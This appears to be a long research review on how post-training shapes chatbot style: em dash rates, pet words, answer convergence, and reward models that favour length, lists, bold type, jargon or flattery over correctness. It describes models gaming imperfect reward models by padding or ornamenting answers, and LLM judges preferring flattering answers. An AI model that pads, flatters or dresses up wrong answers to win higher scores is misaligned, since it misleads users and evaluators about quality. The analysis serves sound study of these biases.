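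The second study doesn't settle the matter, even though most of its participants were African, because it had no comparison group from elsewhere. A direct test would show the same pairs to raters in Nigeria and in Britain. Age could also explain a preference for the words, since raters tend to be young and nearly all of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward acknowledge in the later paper that follow-up work has not substantiated the dialect explanation. A shared dialect alone also wouldn't explain why GPT-4o's favourite words included "tapestry" and the larger Llama 3's included "unease", unless the two companies drew on quite different raters.

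### Em dashes rise in some models and vanish in others

Post-training can also remove a habit. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked twelve instruct models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics and counted the em dashes. In a second round, Freeburg told the models not to use markdown, the symbols chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type.

| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words | With markdown banned |
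|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eight published human essays | 3.23 | – |

GPT-4.1's rate is about three times the human average, but the human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so a large number of dashes in a single text is poor evidence that a model wrote it. OpenAI's rate fell by almost 90% between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, which suggests that developers can change the habit. Freeburg also cites a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had adjusted ChatGPT's use of the dash because of users' preferences.

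Freeburg ran the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same computer to see what post-training did. The base model used four em dashes in 8,186 words (0.49 per 1,000), and the instruct model used none in 9,241. This is limited evidence of a difference, because if both versions used em dashes at the same rate, all four would fall in the base model's text about one time in twenty. The instruct model's rate is more certain than the base model's, because Freeburg's two Llama instruct models also produced no em dashes in about 40,000 words of the main experiment.

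Freeburg concludes that RLHF determines whether em dashes become more common in a model's writing or disappear, but uses "RLHF" to mean all of post-training. The experiment didn't separate the effects of preference training from those of SFT. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published base models for GPT-4.1 or Claude, so nobody outside those companies can check how often the models used em dashes before post-training.

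Freeburg attributes the em dash habit to markdown documents, from which models learn to mark boundaries with dashes of various kinds. On this account, the em dash survives a request for plain prose because it is also ordinary punctuation. This would explain why GPT-4.1 kept most of its dashes when the instructions banned markdown, but it is less clear why Claude lost nearly all of them. Freeburg admits that the theory is hard to test, because post-training could have amplified the tendency in models with a high rate and suppressed it in models with a low one. Sean Goedecke instead proposes that the habit comes from the many nineteenth-century books in the training data. Either source could have given models a tendency for post-training to amplify.

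### Base models and the choice of comparison

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that post-training is not the cause. Five base models, five instruct models and three commercial models each wrote 1,000 texts in response to prompts such as one asking for a detailed analysis of remote work. Mahapatra counted 24 features, including headings, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", and compared their rates with those in large collections of training text. The base models' rates differed from those in the collections by more than 10 per cent on 15 to 20 of the features, and the other models' rates did so on 18 to 23.

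This result does not contradict the finding that base models write much as people do, because the comparisons differ. Reinhart and colleagues compared each model passage with a human passage that continued the same document. Mahapatra compared essays on public issues with the average of the Pile or Dolma, two huge collections of training documents. The Pile includes software repositories and technical forums along with prose. A human essay on remote work would also contain far more sentences beginning with "However" than the average document in such a collection. Mahapatra attributes the divergence mainly to this change of context, which is not evidence of a verbal tic.

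Mahapatra also compared four base models with their instruct versions and found no statistically significant change in the average divergence (p > 0.25 in each case). But the average rose in three of the four pairs, by factors of 13, 2.7 and 2.4, and fell by 14 per cent in the fourth. The test had little power to detect such changes because a few extreme features dominate the averages. In the instruct version of OLMo 1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, headings were about 2,100 times as common as in the training text, which accounts for more than four fifths of that model's average. The Mistral base and instruct models also come from different releases, so post-training is not the only difference between them.

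Mahapatra's 13 models used em dashes at an average of 18 per cent of the human rate, which seems to contradict Freeburg, but much of the conflict comes from the choice of models. GPT-4o mini used them at 129 per cent of the human rate, while the other twelve averaged about 9 per cent. Four of those twelve were versions of Llama, which hardly uses em dashes in Freeburg's data either. Freeburg's figures also put GPT-4o mini 29 per cent above the human rate, but the match is partly luck, because Freeburg's human rate (from published essays) is roughly eight times Mahapatra's (from the Pile) and their counts for GPT-4o mini differ by a similar factor. The studies do disagree about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used em dashes at 2.3 times the human rate in Freeburg's data and at most about 1.1 times in Mahapatra's. Prompts that drew lists instead of essays may explain part of this gap.

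One of Mahapatra's results is harder to explain by the choice of comparison. Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, overused "delve into" the most, at 178 times the rate in the Pile. The phrase may be more common in essays, but every instruct model that answered the same prompts used it less. The base model may have learned it from text written by other chatbots. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, warn that nobody can rule out such text in the training data of recent base models. They regard OpenAI's older davinci-002 as cleaner and compare it to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which is free of fallout.

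Their benchmark supports the matched comparison by Reinhart and colleagues. It gives models the first 500 words of British texts from many genres and compares each continuation with the author's own. It scores every text on six dimensions of style, such as how narrative or how abstract it is. It then divides a model's average shift on each dimension by the standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human texts, since people also change style as they write. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human authors overall. Its continuations differed from the real second halves about as much as those halves differed from the first. Davinci-002 also did well, particularly on a dimension where most other models failed. The instruct version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some of the texts.

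The benchmark also shows that prompts account for part of the difference. Base models continued the text without instructions, while instruct models had to be told to continue it and to write at least 5,000 words. When GPT-3.5 was given ChatGPT's long system prompt, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with a short prompt. Comparing a base model that has no instructions with a chatbot that has many instructions therefore measures the effect of the instructions as well as the training.

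### Comparing SFT with preference training

Researchers can separate the effects of the two stages only if a developer publishes a copy of the model after each one. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, used three such sets of copies to study how similar models' answers are. The test has 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Across 105 models, "oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers to that prompt. Parikh then gave each saved copy the same prompts and measured how often it gave the most common answer among the 105 models.

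| Series | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

SFT brought the largest change in every series. DPO added a little in the two OLMo models and slightly reversed the change in Tülu. Some of the change after SFT only reflects learning to answer the question, since a base model may continue the text without answering. Parikh therefore also looked at the probabilities the models gave to the leading candidate answers, about six for each prompt. The base models already ranked the most common answer first for 56 to 68 per cent of the prompts, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance. In the largest model, SFT left that figure at 68 per cent but gave the top answer a larger share of the probability. So this model largely inherited its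 most common answers, and SFT made it give them more consistently.

One-word answers are very different from prose, and a different measure can implicate a different stage of training. Parikh notes that an earlier study by Liu traced the loss of variety within a model to preference training. Evidence on the Mandarin "not X, but Y" construction also suggests a larger role for preference training. Peng and colleagues counted the construction in the answers of twelve open models from five families. It was more frequent after SFT than in the base model in all five families, and rose again after DPO in both families that had a DPO version. In the preference data, chosen answers were more likely than rejected ones to contain the construction, by 14.7 per cent for Tülu 3 and 26.5 per cent for OLMo 2.

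This is the best evidence so far that preference training strengthens a particular figure of speech, because the habit is more common both in the answers the training rewarded and in the trained model's output. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this is still a correlation. Chosen answers may contain the construction more often because they differ from rejected ones in other ways. The increases are also small in absolute terms. Ten of the twelve open models used the construction less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 in the human texts and 2.4 to 8.7 in the commercial models. The open recipes raised the rate without producing the overuse that readers complain about, so some unpublished part of the commercial recipes must account for much of that overuse.

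A habit that appears during SFT can have an unexpected source. When asked to pick any word, the 105 models in Parikh's census chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never chose it in 199 attempts. After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14 per cent. DPO then reduced its share to 7 per cent, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2 per cent. Parikh found the word in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. In some of those examples, a simulated random-word tool returned "serendipity" more often than any other word.

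The stage at which a habit appears isn't always enough to identify what first produced it. If one of the models that wrote Tülu 3's SFT examples had picked up a pet phrase from preference training, Tülu could learn the phrase by imitation, and someone comparing only Tülu's own stages would attribute it to SFT. A new base model can learn the phrase even earlier, from web pages that a chatbot wrote.

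## Why do reward models give longer answers higher scores?

Length is easier to trace through training than a pet phrase, because anyone can count the words in each answer of a preference dataset. In the post that introduced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) described the model as "often excessively verbose" and gave two causes. One was a bias that human raters introduced into the training data, because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". The other was over-optimisation, in which further training against a reward model keeps raising the score while the answers get worse.

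OpenAI said the longer answers looked more comprehensive but did not say whether they were, and it published no figures. Its trainers wrote example conversations for supervised fine-tuning and also ranked the model's answers, so a preference for longer answers could have come from either stage.

Researchers had noticed longer answers after RLHF since at least 2020, when OpenAI used the method to train models to summarise. According to Singhal and colleagues, most of them dismissed the extra length as a quirk of the PPO algorithm. Singhal and colleagues' 2023 study was the first to examine it in depth.

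### How much of the reward comes from length?

Singhal and colleagues ran RLHF on 7-billion-parameter Llama models with three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack pairs answers from technical question-and-answer sites and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, following instructions to make one of them worse.

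| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
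| Win rate over the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The correlations compare eight answers to the same prompt, so they don't simply reflect the fact that some questions need longer answers than others.

To find out what RLHF had improved, the researchers grouped answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared each group's average score before and after training. If the answers had improved in ways unrelated to length, scores would have risen within the groups. On WebGPT, scores within groups barely rose, and almost all of the gain came from writing longer answers.

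The 2 per cent figure is imprecise because few WebGPT answers from before and after training were similar in length. The share was 15 per cent in a second run, where a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together. The Stack figure probably understates the role of length, because those answers were already close to the experiment's length limit. The method also counts the effect of anything that comes with length, including any extra facts, as an effect of length itself.

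One WebGPT question is why adults don't roll out of bed. The SFT model answered in one sentence about muscle memory and posture. After RLHF, the model answered in seven sentences, which covered safety concerns, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that staying in bed is "mostly a matter of choice and comfort".

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

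$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $\text{len}(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $L$ is a target length, set at 156 for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens earns 1 and an answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5, regardless of content. Models trained on this formula beat the SFT model about as often as models trained with a real reward model did. On WebGPT, the models trained on the formula gave answers averaging 118 tokens, about half as long as those from ordinary RLHF.

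The judges in these comparisons were OpenAI models standing in for human raters, and they may favour length themselves, but length alone didn't determine their choices. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest, those answers won only 48 per cent of comparisons on WebGPT and 52 per cent on RLCD, although they were longer than the answers from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suggest that length-only training did better because its KL penalty discouraged repetition and so pushed the model to add description. A reward for length can therefore improve answers a little. More troublingly, the reward models trained on thousands of human or simulated judgements did hardly any better than the length-only reward.

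### Is the reward model or the algorithm responsible?

Singhal and colleagues tried several changes to PPO, such as strengthening the KL penalty and leaving the longest answers out of training. These changes usually produced shorter answers than ordinary PPO did, but in every run that worked, the answers were still longer than the SFT model's.

Changing the reward model could reverse the effect, so PPO doesn't lengthen answers by itself. When the researchers balanced the Stack data so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with the SFT model's 203, and the judges preferred them to the answers from ordinary PPO. For a reward model trained for harmlessness, the correlation was about −0.3, presumably because refusals are short and safe, and PPO did not lengthen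 answers when it trained against that model.

But imbalanced data is only part of the explanation. Balancing RLCD in the same way reduced its correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62. The raters' preference for length also looks too small to account for such strong correlations. Choosing the longer answer every time would match the human choice in only 55.7 per cent of WebGPT pairs. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found little difference in length in the preference data it examined, where chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Something between the raters' choices and the final scores must strengthen the preference for length.

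### How a small preference becomes a strong correlation

The bias begins with a reasonable judgement, because longer answers often contain more information. Another WebGPT question asks which of four mixtures a magnet will separate. The SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After RLHF, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, in a much longer answer that also went through the other options. A rater would have been right to prefer the longer answer, even though it wrongly attributes the separation to a force between the two metals. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4, acting as a judge, almost always chose the longer answer when the difference in length was large, but cautions that the longer answers may have been more helpful.

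Raters also read selectively. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people compare pairs of answers whose text was blurred until they moved the mouse over it. Participants were especially likely to skip the later parts of answers. Such a rater spends almost no time on a closing paragraph that repeats the opening, but may still take the added length as a sign of thoroughness. The experiment didn't test whether people who skipped more also chose longer answers, and having to uncover the words may have encouraged skipping. But it shows that a rater's choice is weak evidence of the quality of an answer's ending, where summaries and offers of further help usually go.

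People do lean towards the longer answer in other comparisons. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, found that both people and LLM judges slightly preferred longer answers, people a little more so. The preference grew with the difference in length, then weakened once the difference passed 100 words, possibly because the longest answers contained gibberish.

The reward model then has to predict these choices. Length is easy to detect, whereas judging whether advice is correct requires knowledge of the subject. The data also contain few pairs that distinguish length from correctness. Suppose a developer has eight pairs of answers, and a careful reader with plenty of time has decided which answer in each pair is better.

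| Prompt | Better answer | Rater's choice |
|---|---|---|
| How do I repot an orchid? | Longer | Longer |
| How do I appeal a parking fine? | Longer | Longer |
| Why does bread go stale? | Longer | Longer |
| How should I store dahlia bulbs? | Longer | Longer |
| How do I bleed a radiator? | Longer | Shorter |
| Is Lisbon in the same time zone as London? | Shorter | Longer |
| Does "accommodate" have two m's? | Shorter | Longer |
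| How many grams are in an ounce? | Shorter | Shorter |

The rater chose the longer answer six times and the better answer five times, so length is the better predictor. A simple reward model might give an answer $a$ points for being the longer of the two and $b$ points for being the better. In the first five pairs the longer answer is also the better one, so its lead is $a + b$. In the last three the longer answer is worse, and its lead is $a - b$. The Bradley–Terry model fits best when its predictions match the observed shares, which are four out of five and two out of three:

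$$a + b = \ln\frac{4}{1} \approx 1.39, \qquad a - b = \ln\frac{2}{1} \approx 0.69$$

This gives $a \approx 1.04$ and $b \approx 0.35$. Length adds about three times as many points as quality, although the rater chose the better answer most of the time.

Collecting more pairs in the same proportions would leave these numbers unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues point out more generally that many different reward functions can explain the same preference data, however large the sample. The developer needs pairs that compare a good short answer with a worse long one. If the developer added three of these and the rater chose the short answer each time, the longer answer would win two of six such pairs instead of two of three. Then $a - b$ would be about −0.69, and the two values would swap to 0.35 points for length and 1.04 for quality.

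The example overstates what a reward model can do, because it assumes that the model can already recognise the better answer. Singhal and colleagues recorded, over several rounds of training, how far real reward models scored each pair's chosen answer above the rejected one. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, which means the models had learned little from them. The pairs they predicted confidently were mostly ones in which the rater had preferred the longer answer. When they were confidently wrong, they had usually scored a longer answer above a shorter one that the rater preferred. A minority of easy pairs may therefore have influenced the scores disproportionately, which would explain how a 55.7 per cent majority can produce a correlation of 0.72.

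*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found a similar bias in a reward model trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, a public set of rated conversations. When the model scored 4,000 answers from an SFT model, the scores rose strongly with length. The paper treats length as a confounder, a factor related both to what the raters wanted and to what they chose. On this account, the usual test misses the problem because it uses pairs held back from the same dataset, where longer answers win at the same rate, so a reward model that relies on length can still do well. The weakness shows up once PPO starts producing text unlike the answers people rated.

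Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) offer a broader explanation in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. A reward model has to combine accuracy, relevance, concision and much else in a single number. They hypothesize that this compression preserves features that are easy to represent, such as length, better than features that are hard to represent, such as concision. This fits a finding they cite that models which score reasoning one step at a time also gave higher scores to longer steps when the logic was the same.

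### Why DPO has the same problem

DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, but it still makes answers longer. Singhal and colleagues found that it lengthened them by 64 per cent on WebGPT, 22 per cent on Stack and 15 per cent on RLCD.

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) investigated the cause with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and two sets of human preferences. The chosen answers were slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in Anthropic's data and 37.9 against 35.2 in a set of Reddit post summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. On the Anthropic data, their length nearly doubled within the first tenth of the first pass through the pairs.

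The score that DPO implies for an answer is a sum over its tokens:

$$\hat{r}(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Each token $y_t$ has one term, which depends on the prompt and the tokens before it, $y_{<t}$. The term is positive if training made that token more likely and negative if it made it less likely. Park and colleagues found that this implicit score had little or no relation to length for answers in the training data, but that length accounted for 30 to 46 per cent of the variation in score for answers the trained model wrote.

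They attribute the bias to answers unlike those in the training data. DPO trains the model on a fixed set of pairs, so nobody rates the much longer answers that the model begins to write, and the loss doesn't correct the model if it exaggerates a slight preference for length.

Part of that 30 to 46 per cent may come from how the score is calculated. A trained model tends to choose tokens that training made more likely, so the terms in the sum are positive on average, and a longer answer has more of them. The scores of the model's own answers would therefore tend to correlate somewhat with length even if the model had no preference for length. The doubling in answer length is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how the score is calculated.

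### Do newer reward models still favour length?

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now select their preference data to counter it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent and highly ranked. The test used school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often with or without the padding.

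All five reward models failed this test. An older model from the OpenAssistant project did no better than chance at preferring the ordinary correct answers to the incorrect one, but it usually preferred the padded correct answers. Several of the newer models had the opposite fault and sometimes gave a short wrong answer a higher score than a long correct one.

Training with one of these newer models can still lengthen answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used one of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, to train Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with standard GRPO. The average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of demanding user requests, grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Qwen3-8B's separate reasoning mode was off, so the extra tokens were in the answers themselves.

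The reward model may be neutral about length in arithmetic but not elsewhere, which would make the two results compatible. The padding in the mathematics test added nothing to a correct solution, but extra material can more easily look useful in a response to a request for advice or an explanation. Fein and colleagues also found that the same reward model's scores rose with length across a broader set of prompts, with a correlation of 0.27, although this may be partly because harder prompts need longer answers.

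The evidence that the longer answers were better is mixed. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 77.2 to 90.6 on Arena-Hard-Auto, but that score isn't adjusted for length. On AlpacaEval, another chat test, Li and colleagues reported a length-adjusted score, which rose only from 50.2 to 53.5 while the answers grew from 778 tokens to 1,670. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the adjusted score fell from 40.1 to 33.9 as its answers grew from 737 tokens to 1,993. Qwen3-8B also didn't need such long answers to improve. When the researchers scaled down the reward for longer answers, it reached 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto with answers of 1,178 tokens.

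### Telling useful detail from padding

Extra length helps when it supplies something the reader needs, such as a missing step, an exception that applies to their case, or enough reasoning to check a conclusion. But an answer's length doesn't show whether it meets such a need. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, but that answers that won more comparisons tended to do worse on the aspects of quality that matter for patients' safety.

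Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if an answer's true quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all other measured features are held constant. Whether length is spurious therefore depends on what else the researcher measures. Length will seem valuable if the researcher doesn't count the correct and relevant facts in each answer, because longer answers tend to contain more of them. Including that count attributes the value to the facts instead of the length.

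Ordinary preference data rarely allow such a comparison. *JudgmentBench* (2026) asked people to compare outputs of deliberately different quality, but the better output was also the longer one in 99.3 per cent of the original pairs. People chose the better output 66.9 per cent of the time, and they could have been responding to either its quality or its length. Twelve of the annotators therefore returned to judge pairs in which the weaker output was now longer. This still doesn't completely separate quality from length, because a model that lengthens an output may also add useful analysis or new mistakes.

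Repeating text avoids that difficulty, since a second copy of a paragraph can't contain anything new. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) tested LLM judges on answers lengthened by copying and pasting. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge chose these answers significantly more often than the 70-billion-parameter one did. But literal repetition is much easier to notice than the padding chatbots usually write, so a judge could pass this test and still reward a needless summary.

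A more realistic test would start from a short answer and make two longer versions of equal length. For the question about sleep, one version could add what to do after waking at three in the morning, and the other could restate the original tips in new words. People would need to check that the first addition is correct and that the second adds no information. If a reward model raises its score equally for both, it is rewarding length. If it scores the first version higher, the difference between the two scores measures the effect of the extra advice. Giving the same three answers to hurried raters and to raters with time to read closely would show how much of the preference for length comes from skimming.

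## Do reward models also favour jargon, heavy formatting and ornate prose?

The elaborate answer to the question about sleep was longer and also had a title, headings and lists. To find out which of these features a reward model favours, researchers have to change one at a time and keep the rest of the answer the same. They also need to test people, trained reward models and LLM judges separately, because the three favour different features.

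### Adding one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote the answer to add one feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original answer, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

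One sample pair answers a question about the benefits of exercise. The plain version is "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." The version with jargon begins "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis through systolic/diastolic regulation" and later mentions "adipocyte lipolysis", the breakdown of fat. The two make much the same claim, but a reader without medical training could not tell. The method is imperfect, because adding jargon also lengthened the sentence.

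The researchers prepared 100 pairs for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, they used real questions from Arena. For flattery, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and for vagueness they used research questions about language technology. Four reward models, all trained on the public Skywork preference data, scored the pairs. Three people also judged each pair by majority vote. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs, and online workers in Britain and the United States judged the rest.

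| Feature added | Reward models chose the altered version | People chose the altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often |
| Flattery | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

The human percentages for length and jargon come from about 90 pairs each, left after removing ties and split votes, so they could be wrong by eight to ten points in either direction. The gaps between people and reward models are much larger than that.

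The result for length seems to contradict datasets such as WebGPT, where people slightly preferred longer answers. But longer WebGPT answers often contained more information, whereas here GPT-4o had instructions to lengthen the answer and change nothing else. The participants also had to justify every choice in writing, so they probably read more closely than a hurried rater.

The reward models chose the answer with jargon slightly less than half the time, so they barely penalised jargon, while people penalised it more. They also disagreed with the human verdict on more than half of the jargon pairs. Two judges choosing independently at these overall rates would disagree on about 49 per cent, so the reward models' choices did not predict which answers people would find worse for the jargon.

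The published agreement rates imply that all three people chose the same version in about a third of the jargon pairs and only a sixth of the length pairs. So for length, the overall percentages are better evidence than comparing verdicts pair by pair.

The LLM judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their preferences differed from those of the reward models. They chose the flattering version 75 to 85 per cent of the time, whereas people were evenly divided. Their choices also differed widely from people's on length and vagueness. A developer who replaces human raters with LLM judges may therefore add a preference for flattery that the raters did not have.

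### Traces in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one answer was formatted as a list, it was the chosen answer 65.5 per cent of the time; when only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to favour lists or jargon.

The figure for jargon is far from the 20.9 per cent of controlled pairs in which people preferred it. The likely reason, as with length, is that in ordinary preference data the answer with more technical terms may also be better informed, so the label rewards both. The rewrites have the terms without the extra knowledge, and people dislike them. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the jargon was more noticeable when nothing else in the pair differed.

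Across the five features, the average correlation between the amount of a feature and the reward models' choices in the controlled pairs was +0.36, compared with −0.12 for people's choices. The paper takes this as a sign that training exaggerates slight patterns in the data. The evidence is indirect, since a correlation in the data and a similar preference in the model do not prove that one caused the other. An experiment on formatting provides stronger evidence.

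### Bold type, lists and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared the formatting of chosen and rejected answers in several datasets. People voting on Arena tended to choose answers with more bold type, lists and exclamation marks, and so did GPT-4 as the judge in AlpacaEval. GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger, and it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. These comparisons can't show that anyone chose an answer because of its formatting, since better models may also format more heavily.

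The researchers therefore removed a feature from answers that contained it, then asked GPT-4 Turbo and several open models to choose between the two versions. No people took part. A judge that ignored formatting would choose the formatted version 50 per cent of the time.

| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
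| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| OffsetBias (reward model) | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% |

All three reward models favoured bold type, but two strongly favoured responses without emojis. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to reduce other biases, favoured lists more strongly than FsfairX did.

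To test how easily such a preference arises, Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with bold type or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. This model chose the version with a list 51 per cent of the time. They then added a few pairs in which the answers differed only in whether they used a list, and always marked the one with the list as preferred. The new reward model chose lists 71.5 per cent of the time when these pairs made up 0.14 per cent of the data, or about one pair in 700, and 77.5 per cent of the time when they made up 0.7 per cent. Bold type took slightly more data. The model chose it 57.5 per cent of the time before any pairs were added, 61 per cent with the smaller share and 88 per cent with the larger.

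So few pairs had such a large effect partly because the rest of the dataset contained no lists, and within the added pairs only the list could explain the label. Ordinary preference data include many pairs in which the answer with a list loses, and these would weaken the effect. The researchers also built the test pairs in the same way as the added ones, which makes the preference look as strong as possible. Even so, the experiment shows that a formatting preference in the data can cause one in the reward model.

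The preference also carried over to language models trained against these reward models. Llama 3 8B used more bold type and lists after DPO, and the increase was larger when the reward model was biased towards them. It used somewhat more even with the reward model whose preference data contained no formatted answers. That reward model started as a copy of Llama 3's instruct version, which already used a lot of formatting, so the preference may have come from there.

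Rewarding formatting is sometimes justified. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and in the controlled rewrites people chose the structured version about as often as the reward models did. A preference for formatting is clearly a fault when it leads a reward model to choose a worse answer.

### When the better-looking answer is wrong

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests for this fault. One example uses Schrödinger's cat, the imaginary cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer that names the idea as quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a closing remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, higher than the correct answer's.

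RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each comes with a correct (or, for safety, appropriate) answer and a faulty one. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both, so the reward model can't find the better answer by recognising the better writer. People checked the chat answers, and programs checked the code and mathematics. GPT-4o then produced three versions of every answer:

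- a concise version with only the key information;
- a detailed version in plain text;
- a detailed version with markdown formatting.

In the chat section, the correct answers average 40, 351 and 423 tokens in these three styles.

Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the faulty one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which the benchmark groups by style. The correct answer is more elaborate in the three Easy comparisons, the styles match in the three Normal ones, and the faulty answer is more elaborate in the three Hard ones. A reward model that responded only to style would score 100 per cent on Easy, about 50 on Normal and zero on Hard, while one that responded only to correctness would score the same on all three.

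| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B trained on Skywork data (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| The same, with reweighted data (2026) | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

The Skywork model had the best average of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested, but it did worse than chance on the Hard comparisons, where the correct answer was the plainer one. In mathematics it got only 28.4 per cent of them right. SOLAR, a chat model trained with DPO whose probabilities served as scores, had the opposite bias and did better when the correct answer was plainer. A preference for elaborate answers is therefore common, but not every model had it.

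Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, which should keep style from affecting the correctness score. Its correctness scores distinguished good answers from bad ones in the safety section. In mathematics and code, the scores for correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily, so scoring verbosity separately helped little there.

The two newest rows come from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). They trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on an unaltered version of the Skywork data, then trained it again with some pairs weighted more and others less, to raise accuracy on Hard and lower it on Easy. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on Hard, fell by 14.0 on Easy and hardly changed on Normal. The second model relied less on style but was no better at recognising a correct answer when the styles matched.

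Gemma 2 9B does not represent the best current reward models. Wang, Donoway and Murfet report that a newer Skywork series, whose developers selected 26 million training pairs from a pool of 40 million, was the most resistant to length and formatting. But in the arithmetic test by Fein and colleagues, models from that series sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Removing one bias by selecting data can apparently produce the opposite bias on another kind of prompt.

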